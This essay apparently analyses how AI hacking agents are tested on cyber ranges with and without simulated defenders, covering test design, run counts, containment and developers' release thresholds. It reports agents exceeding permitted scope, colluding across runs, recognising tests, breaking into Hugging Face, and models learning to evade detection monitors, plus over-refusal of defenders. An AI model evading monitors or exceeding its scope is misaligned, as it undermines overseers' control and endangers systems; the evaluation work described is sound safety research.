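The problem is more serious if a developer trains models on a range with a detector. A model that loses its reward whenever the detector fires could learn to avoid detection in general, including by the monitoring that keeps tests safe. According to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Anthropic suspended part of its riskier training for several weeks to build in a safeguard against rewarding such evasion. It would be safer to keep the detectors used in defended tests out of training. Evaluators may also want to give developers the scores without the full alert logs, though developers could use those logs to build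 better safeguards.

An AI defender can both follow rules and investigate. The central managers on MHBench cost at most $6.41 in model fees for a one-hour session, so 42 sessions would cost less than $270. At the same hourly rate, a 15-hour session would cost up to about $100, which is still cheap compared with paying an analyst.

The main drawback of an AI defender is that it changes whenever someone updates its model. If attackers and defenders both improve between two tests, the success rate could stay the same even though the attacker has become far more dangerous to a company with last year's defences. Evaluators can deal with this by testing each new attacker against both an old defender that they never change and the best one available.

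The unchanging defender should probably run on an open-weight model stored on the evaluators' own computers, since a provider can withdraw a model from its online service. Test platforms can disappear too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that the security training company Hack The Box discontinued Battlegrounds, its platform for live attack-and-defence contests, so nobody can reproduce the benchmarks that depended on it.

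AI defenders may also share a blind spot with the attacker if both run on the same model. In the experiments so far, the defenders knew an attack was coming. Mixing in attack-free sessions would make their task more like an analyst's and show how often they act when there is no attack.

Human defenders give the most direct evidence about human security teams, but they are by far the most expensive option. Covering 42 attacks of 15.4 hours each takes one analyst 647 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work, and a realistic team has more than one person on duty. Ghanem thought good ranges were scarce partly because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks, and those same people would make the best defenders in a test.

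Human analysts differ in ability, get tired and remember earlier attacks. Evaluators can reduce these problems by assigning analysts to runs at random, limiting their shifts and changing names and details of the network between runs. They can't eliminate the problems, so it probably makes more sense to use human analysts in a few runs to check a cheaper AI defender. If a human team usually takes six hours to contain an attack and the AI defender takes ten minutes, evaluators could delay the AI defender's response to match.

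### A worked protocol

Suppose evaluators want to know how much a defended network would reduce one agent's chance of stealing a company's research database. They build a range with a realistic company network and run the same agent under four conditions:

1. No defence. The network has ordinary weaknesses, and nobody is watching.
2. Hardening only. Engineers have patched the software, changed preset passwords and restricted access, but there are no sensors or defenders.
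3. Monitoring only. The network is the same as in the first condition, with sensors and a defender who judges the alerts but has no power to act.
4. Hardening with response. The network is as secure as in the second condition, and the defender can isolate machines, lock accounts and reset credentials.

The agent's model, tools, starting position, token budget and time limit are the same throughout. The military-range comparison in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was hard to interpret partly because the attacker had far more time when there was no defender.

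Comparing the hardening-only condition with the hardening-plus-response condition shows how much detection and response add to a fairly secure network, but not how much they would add to a badly secured one, where there may be more attacks to stop. If the budget allows, evaluators should add a fifth condition with response but no hardening. The monitoring-only condition can't replace it, because the defender in that condition never acts.

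The network also needs ordinary background activity, or every alert would point to the attacker. Simulated employees can log in, open files and make mistakes, while backups run overnight and an administrator occasionally does something unusual late at night. This activity should be the same in every condition. Making it convincing takes a lot of work, because an agent might recognize simulated employees by regular patterns, such as opening the same folder every nine minutes.

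#### What to tell the agent

Evaluators should give the agent the same instructions in all four conditions. For example, they could tell it each time that defenders may be watching and that it may lose access if it is detected. Otherwise, a difference in the instructions could explain a difference in the results.

The agent might still work out that it is in a test. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an agent in a sandbox with almost no outside network access and asked it to find out what it could about its situation. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the full name of the person running it. AISI had asked it to look, so this doesn't show that agents usually investigate their surroundings during a test.

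An agent that recognises a test might be less careful because it concludes that no real security team is watching, or more restrained because it infers that researchers are, so the effect on the results is hard to predict. Evaluators can remove their organisation's name from machines and accounts, and check the transcripts for remarks about being in a test. If the success rate in runs with such remarks is very different from the rate in the other runs, the overall figure is less reliable.

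#### Which defenders, and which rules

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on good practice in AI safety testing, starts evaluation design with threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, what they want and how they would do it. A test that includes defenders also needs a model of the defender, because a single "defended" score would combine results for very different organisations.

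Three defender profiles would cover much of the range. One defender might have basic alerts that somebody reads during office hours. Another might have good endpoint protection and a contractor who responds within a day. A third might have a team that responds within an hour at any time. The runs under hardening with response have to be repeated for each profile, but the undefended runs don't, since their results stay the same. The monitoring runs may also need repeating if the products differ a lot, but evaluators can often apply different alert rules to the same recorded logs.

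Evaluators should choose the detection rules before they see any attacks. They can adjust the rules during a week of background activity, until the defender gets a manageable number of alerts, and then freeze them. If they changed the rules after reading the agent's logs, they could write one that catches exactly what the agent did, and the test would make the defence look much better than it was. They should also set the response times and define a serious alert before they see any attacks.

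#### What to measure

The main result is the share of runs in which the agent reaches its objective before containment. In the conditions without response, it is simply the share that reach the objective within the time limit. Evaluators should also record four other things:

- Time to detection, from the first action that the defender could have noticed to the moment when the defender recognises an attack.
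- Time to containment, from that same first action to the point at which the agent can no longer advance.
- Damage done by then, such as the number of machines taken over and the amount of data copied.
- False alarms, including alerts about harmless activity and any legitimate users or services that the defender cut off.

Keeping services running matters because a defender can always stop an attack by disconnecting everything, much as happened on the 30-host network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Automatically checking every few minutes whether employees can still log in and open their files would catch this. Evaluators could decide in advance that a defence fails if it interrupts the company's work for more than, say, an hour.

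The table gives invented results for 42 runs per condition, with one defender profile.

| Condition | Reached the objective before containment | Median time to detection | Median time to containment | Median machines lost | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25 (60%) | None | None | 12 | None |
| Hardening only | 17 (40%) | None | None | 7 | None |
| Monitoring only | 24 (57%) | 5 hours | None | 12 | 20 |
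| Hardening with response | 6 (14%) | 4 hours | 9 hours | 3 | 20 |

These results would be strong evidence that response helped. If response made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 17 and 6 successes would occur less than 1% of the time. The evidence for hardening would be weaker, since a gap as large as the one between 25 and 17 would occur about 8% of the time if hardening made no difference. The sensors don't seem to have changed the agent's success rate, but the true effect could still be around 20 percentage points in either direction.

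Some runs will end without detection, and evaluators have to include them when they calculate the median time to detection. Suppose a defender detects 22 of 42 attacks, with a median time of three hours for those it detects. Reporting only that median would make the defender look excellent, although it missed nearly half of the attacks. It is clearer to report the share of all attacks detected within one hour, four hours, a day and so on.

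### How many runs does it take?

Suppose a defence cuts an agent's true success rate from 60% to 30%. Evaluators usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called the power of the test, and at most a 5% chance of finding one where there is none, called the significance level. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

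$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 60% and 30%, $\bar p$ is 45% and the formula gives 42 runs per condition. The formula is approximate, and a stricter test that statisticians often use for small samples would need about 49.

Most range results in this field come from far fewer runs. With 10 runs per condition, evaluators would have only about a 26% chance of detecting the fall in success rate from 60% to 30%, and with 12, about a 31% chance. Even if they saw exactly 6 successes in 10 runs without the defence and 3 in 10 with it, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time if the defence had no effect.

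Smaller effects need many more runs, while very large ones need few.

| Success without the defence | Success with it | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 10 |
| 60% | 30% | 42 |
| 30% | 10% | 62 |
| 60% | 45% | 173 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |

Ten runs may therefore be enough to show that an excellent defence works, but not to tell a fairly good defence from a useless one. The last row matters for the best-defended organisations. Cutting a risk from 10% to 5% would be valuable to a power company, but a test would need 870 runs across the two conditions to detect that reduction reliably.

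The protocol's four conditions require 168 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, the attacker's model fees would be about $28,000. Time is the harder constraint, because at the median length of 15.4 hours, evaluators with four days of access would need 27 copies of the range running at once. Using all three defender profiles would require 252 runs, about $42,000 and about 40 copies. These figures would fall if containment ended some runs early and rise if failed runs continued to the time limit.

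Evaluators should also plan spare runs in case some fail. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, infrastructure failures cut short eight of ten runs with an older Claude model on a commercial practice network. Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of runs needed. Evaluators who make three comparisons and want no more than a 5% chance of any false finding need about 57 runs per condition instead of 42.

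All these figures assume that runs are independent, which human defenders make less likely. If six analysts handle seven attacks each, two attacks handled by the same analyst will tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, $\rho$, and find the number of independent runs that would be equally informative by dividing the total by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per analyst. With seven runs each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.2, so 42 runs are worth only about 19 independent ones. Adding analysts would therefore help more than giving the same six people more attacks.

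Agents can also affect other runs. AISI reported that during its July incident, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and that later agents found and reused accounts the first agent had set up. One lucky discovery could then lead to success in several runs, so evaluators need to keep runs separate for statistical reasons as well as for safety.

Evaluators may be able to save runs by stopping early where the answer is already clear. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Evaluators have to set the stopping rule in advance. If they checked after every run and stopped as soon as the difference looked significant, they would find effects that don't exist far more than 5% of the time.

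### Keeping the test contained

Adding a defender to the simulated company doesn't make the test itself safer, so evaluators still need their own monitoring and a way to stop the agent if it escapes the test environment. These safeguards must affect the result as little as possible.

AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September 2026, after making changes with support from the NCSC. It restricted internet access, added monitoring of runs, and reviewed how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI had said in its August report on the incident that evaluators would have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. The new monitoring was meant to flag or block actions outside the task while the agent was still working.

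Restricting internet access makes a test less realistic, but evaluators could recover some realism by putting common tools and a copy of public documentation inside the range.

Reviewing the test design matters especially for well-defended ranges. In some of AISI's July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more inventive and less acceptable methods, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Hardening a network and adding a defender make the task harder, so they could increase the pressure to exceed the permitted scope. AISI now checks that an intended solution exists. When a test is meant to find out whether the defence can be beaten, evaluators can't promise a solution, but they could tell the agent that giving up is acceptable.

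Anthropic introduced similar rules for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. Dey reports that these organisations must isolate the systems, allow no internet access by default, check security before testing and monitor the model throughout. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that testers should first have the model look for flaws in the test environment, under close human supervision. This seems sensible, since an agent that can find a way out will do less harm if someone is watching for that.

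Government guidance covers many of the same measures. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include allowing connections only to approved addresses, checking that monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting agents, and using canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area.

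A canary outside the range and a honeypot inside it work in the same way. The simulated defenders should respond if the agent touches the honeypot, but evaluators should stop the run if it touches the canary.

Anthropic's automatic safety monitoring uses a classifier, a program that labels activity, to identify when a model is trying to escape its test environment or aggressively probing it. The monitoring blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. But a hacking test requires the agent to probe its target aggressively, and the classifier may sometimes mistake the target for the test environment. If it does, it will stop noisy agents more often than quiet ones and make the simulated defenders look better than they are.

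Evaluators should report runs that safety monitoring stopped as a separate outcome, not as containment by the defender. Suppose safety monitoring stops 6 of 42 runs and the agent reaches its objective in 15 of the other 36. The success rate in the completed runs is 42%. Across all 42 runs, it would have been 36% if every stopped run had failed and 50% if every one had succeeded.

It also helps to keep a precise record of each test environment. SC Media's commentary recommends recording which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what had changed. If evaluators later find a mistake like the router error in Zero Energy, they can work out which runs it affected and repeat only those.

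## What can a release decision conclude from a test without defenders?

AI developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a new model needs before release. A company first sets a capability threshold, which describes the abilities a model would need to enable severe harm. It then tests the model. If it concludes the model has reached the threshold, it adds safeguards, limits who can use the model or delays the release.

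A threshold could instead be based on risk, such as the likelihood and severity of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body for AI developers, says that risk thresholds measure danger more directly but are hard to apply because future risks are uncertain. Most developers therefore use capability thresholds. Capability thresholds make it easy to leave defenders out, because whether a victim would notice an attack seems to concern risk rather than the model.

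### Does "hardened" include defenders?

The Forum's guidance, published in February 2026, lists its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January.

| Company | What the model must be able to do | Must it beat active defenders? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Not stated |
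| OpenAI, Critical level | Develop "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal | Not stated |
| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example through "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" | Only in that example |
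| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated |

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company still used the same Critical conditions in September 2026, but it was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording may change. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may well have changed their wording since January.

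OpenAI probably uses "hardened" to mean securely configured. In its own tests, it uses the word for a browser and an operating system with their built-in protections, neither of which comes with a security team. The lack of defenders hardly matters for the first Critical condition, because an attacker can develop an exploit on their own computer, where no victim could notice. It matters much more for the second condition, because a complete attack has to take place on the victim's network. A model could meet that condition on a range like Zero Energy if "hardened" means patched and well configured, but not if it also means that defenders respond to attacks.

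Of these thresholds, only Anthropic's mentions detection. An offence-only test can't show that an intrusion is hard to detect unless evaluators at least record the alerts. But a model could reach Anthropic's threshold without being stealthy, because the examples also include discovering chains of zero-day exploits and developing complex malware.

Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't describe the target. Defenders still matter in principle, because expected harm depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do before someone stops them. A range without defenders doesn't measure the defenders' effect, so Google DeepMind's evaluators would have to estimate it.

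Meta is more specific. One of its thresholds is the automated compromise of a company-sized network protected by best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. Both are hardening measures rather than active defence. The Forum acknowledges limited consensus on what counts as best practice in security, and suggests that developers may need to agree on a definition of "state of the art". It would help if developers treated hardening and active defence as separate requirements, as AISI did in April when it promised ranges that were "hardened and defended".

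### Ruling out and ruling in

A model that can't get through an unwatched network is unlikely to get through it once a security team is added, but one that can might still fail against the team. Failure in an offence-only test is therefore better evidence about well-defended targets than success is, provided that elicitation was strong.

Suppose that before a test, evaluators think there is a chance $u$ that the model can beat the undefended network and a chance $d$ that it could beat a defended version. If every model that can beat the defended version can also beat the undefended one, then a success raises the second chance from $d$ to

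$$\frac{d}{u}$$

If $d$ is 4% and $u$ is 20%, a success raises the chance that the model could beat the defended network from 4% to 20%. If $u is instead 95%, because the evaluators were already almost sure that the model would pass, a success raises that chance only to 4.2%. So when every strong model passes a test, another pass gives almost no evidence about defended targets. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy was more informative, because AISI had not expected it. But even after a surprising success, the model may still be more likely to fail than to succeed against a defender.

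If capable models always passed the test, a failure would reduce the chance to zero. If a capable model fails 30% of the time, through bad luck or too small a budget, a failure reduces the chance from 4% to about 1.4%.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts but never solved Zero Energy. Its failure on Zero Energy, even without defenders, is a good reason to doubt that it could have solved it with a capable security team on duty. But the failure doesn't show that the model is harmless, since many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

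A model rated below Critical can still cause harm. Axios reports that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and separate from Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the model that broke in had not received that rating.

The number of runs also limits what a developer can rule out. A model with a 22% success rate would fail twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 300 consecutive failures. A 1% success rate could still matter if thousands of people tried to misuse the model.

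If a test does rule out a capability, that conclusion also applies only to the model tested. GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July, and by September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which did solve Zero Energy. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability will slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

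OpenAI made two decisions about GPT-6 Astra, and they required different amounts of evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached Critical.

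Taking precautions in August was sensible because OpenAI could lift a pause if later tests were reassuring but could not undo an attack by a model it had failed to contain.

The evidence for the September decision came mostly from attacks on software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and exploited a different one from memory instead.

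To reduce this problem, OpenAI collected 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra wrote working exploits for them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. On another internal test, using software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one.

The most convincing evidence came from two tests on widely used products, a browser and an operating system. Astra had the products' source code, web access and up to 64 subagents. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating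 system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two Critical conditions this evidence meets. The evidence fits the first, on zero-day exploits, much better than the second. But the first condition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and a browser and an operating system aren't obviously many, although Irregular adds a widely used database and a mobile device.

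The system card repeats Irregular's finding that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, which seems at odds with OpenAI's claim that the model can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems. The difference may come from what each tester counted as hardened, or from how much time and help the model had. Irregular's seven hardest challenges are too few to resolve it, because a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. OpenAI also treats its capability results as a lower bound, much as AISI does.

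OpenAI doesn't describe a defender responding to the attack in any of its cyber capability tests. The closest evidence is Astra's score in Irregular's evasion exercises, which was practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The evidence that Astra can attack "well-protected systems" is about software with strong built-in protections, not companies with security teams.

This doesn't undermine the Critical rating, because the first condition requires only that the model can develop exploits. An attacker would then have to use them. The browser attack works when the browser opens a malicious file, and the victim's defenders might still catch what the attacker does next.

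Zero Energy is better evidence on the second condition, but AISI published the results three months after the decision. cursdeguvernare.ro reports that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems right if "hardened" means securely configured, but if it includes a team that responds, the results don't show whether the second condition is met.

### The case for deciding on offence-only results

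Caution is the main reason not to wait for a defended test. If a developer releases a dangerous model without restrictions, the harm could be much greater than the cost of restricting a safe one. Let $H$ be the harm from an unrestricted model that can beat defended targets, $C$ the cost of restricting a model that can't, and $p$ the probability that the model can. Restricting the model is better on average when

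$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If $H$ is 20 times $C$, the developer should restrict the model when $p$ is above 4.8%. In the earlier example, a surprising success raised $p$ to 20%, which would justify restrictions, but a success that everybody expected left it at 4.2%, just below the cutoff. If $H$ is only three times $C$, the cutoff is 25%, and neither success would justify restrictions. The calculation leaves out harm to organisations with poor defences. An offence-only success is more direct evidence of that harm, and including it would strengthen the case for restrictions.

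There are also practical reasons to test without defenders. These tests are easier to repeat, so a developer can compare a new model with the last one. A developer also can't know whose network an attacker will choose, and defences vary widely between victims. The assumption that nobody responds is at least clear, and it is accurate for some victims.

Caution matters most for open-weight models. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards after release, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A reassuring result from a test with defenders would have to hold for as long as copies are in use, however much attackers' tools improve. For closed models, restrictions may only delay attackers until open models catch up. In 2025, AISI estimated that gap at 6 to 10 months, and its more recent estimate is 4 to 6 months. But a few months could still be enough to fix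 many of the flaws that a model can find.

The best reply is that $C$ is larger than it looks, because restrictions also affect defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading AI models have refused requests from many defenders at high rates. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt legitimate work.

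Developers can reduce this drawback by giving approved defenders more access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one tier for general defensive work and another for authorised security testing with specialised models. But the Forum warns that smaller organisations may lack the staff or resources to meet strict vetting requirements. Some of them probably also have nobody watching their alerts, so those that most need help could be among the last to get it.

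### The case for adding defended results

Results from tests with defenders could make restrictions more proportionate. If a model succeeds against unmonitored networks but almost always fails against a team that responds within an hour, a developer might give vetted defenders access sooner. Governments could also tell companies which defences work, which would be more useful than warning them that AI has beaten a hardened network. Such a warning could cause needless alarm, and if several passed without harm, companies might ignore the next one.

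A test with a defender could give false reassurance, because the result depends heavily on the defender, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* showed. A developer that wants to release a model has a commercial reason to prefer a strong defender. A very good one could make almost any model look safe, even though criminals can choose victims with worse defences.

Choosing the defenders in advance and including a weak one would help. A developer would still be unwise to drop its safeguards because a model had failed against a few defenders. Success in a test without defenders seems a good enough reason to add safeguards, especially before an open-weight release. Tests with defenders are more useful for deciding which safeguards to relax and for whom, and what to tell potential victims.

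The Frontier Model Forum's guidance allows this approach but doesn't require it. It advises developers to base threshold decisions on several evaluations, because one is unlikely to be conclusive. It also notes that cyber ranges may miss real-world conditions because they have no defenders. But it says the field doesn't yet know which combination of evidence is enough, so a developer could follow the guidance without running any tests with defenders. The Forum also wants developers to state the assumptions behind their threat models. Its examples concern attackers' skills and resources, and developers could add how quickly they expect a victim to respond.

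### Two lines instead of one score

Combining defended and undefended results into one score would hide differences that matter to a release decision. Suppose one model succeeds in 90% of undefended runs and 10% of defended ones, while another succeeds in 50% of both. Both average 50%, but the first is a serious threat to companies that don't monitor their networks, even though the defender stops it most of the time. The second succeeds less often on an undefended network, and adding the defender doesn't reduce its success rate.

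Evaluators could publish two lines instead. The first would give the result with nobody responding, along with the starting position, the budget and any automatic defences. The second would give the result against each named defence, including who responded, how quickly, whether they expected an attack and how many runs there were. Existing results would look like this:

| Model and network | Capability with nobody responding | Outcome against named defences |
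|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy | Failed every run | Not tested |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, starting inside the network | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on the enterprise range in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Took over 6 and 11 hosts, in two sessions | Took over 6 hosts against an Opus 4.6 defender and 11 against alias2-mini, with one run each |

Evaluators should write "not tested" rather than leave the second line out. Otherwise, some readers will assume that a model with a perfect score can beat a security team, and others that any security team would stop it.

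Naming the defence also matters. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* advertises the 0–55% figure from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, but that figure doesn't show customers that the company's own model, alias2-mini, made no measurable difference on one of the networks.

Developers could write their thresholds in the same way. Instead of "hardened targets", OpenAI could specify a patched network with nobody responding for one level, and the same network with a team that responds within an hour for the next. Each threshold would need a date, because a defence that stops this year's models may not stop next year's. Naming a security product that failed could help attackers, so evaluators might describe the type of defence publicly and give the details only to the product's maker and government agencies.
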